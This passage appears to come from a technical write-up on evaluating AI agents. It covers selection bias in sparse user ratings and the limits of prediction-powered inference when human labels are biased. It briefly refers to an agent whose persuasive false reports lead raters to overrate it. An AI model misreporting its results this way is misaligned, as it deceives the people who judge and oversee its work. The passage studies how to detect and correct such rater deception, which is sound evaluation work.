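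*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that people mostly give feedback when something has gone wrong. It cites a deployed system whose feedback suggested a quality of 34%, when the corrected estimate was 83%. PULSE's average rating of 4.07 out of 5 suggests that its ratings didn't come mostly from dissatisfied users, but we can't tell from it what the 95% who gave no rating thought.

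Chen and colleagues found similar agent failures and user sentiment in rated and unrated sessions, and suggest that users who left no rating had similar experiences to those who did. This is somewhat reassuring, but the 15 features predict ratings poorly, so the two groups could match on all of them and still differ in satisfaction. The team could test this by paying users to rate their own sessions in a random sample of a few hundred.

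### Why better statistics can't fix biased labels

Prediction-powered inference estimates the average label that people would give, not how often the agent succeeded, even with a random sample and an independent grader. If people are fooled, the estimate contains the same error, with a narrower confidence interval than human labels alone would give.

In the earlier example of persuasive false reports, raters passed 61.3% of B's attempts and 57.8% of A's, although A was the better agent. A perfect grader that reads the airline's records would pass 60% of A's attempts and 55% of B's. The unweighted formula treats every difference from the human labels as the grader's error, so it would subtract 2.2 percentage points from A and add 6.3 to B, reversing the grader's correct ranking.

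The method can help if the developer treats the ordinary human labels as the predictions and a careful check of the airline's records as the label. Checking a random sample of each agent's attempts, passes and failures alike, would show that raters are about 6 points too generous to B and 2 points too harsh on A. With a very large number of ordinary labels, about 470 careful checks per agent would give an 80% chance of detecting A's true 5-point lead, compared with about 1,530 if the developer used careful checks alone.
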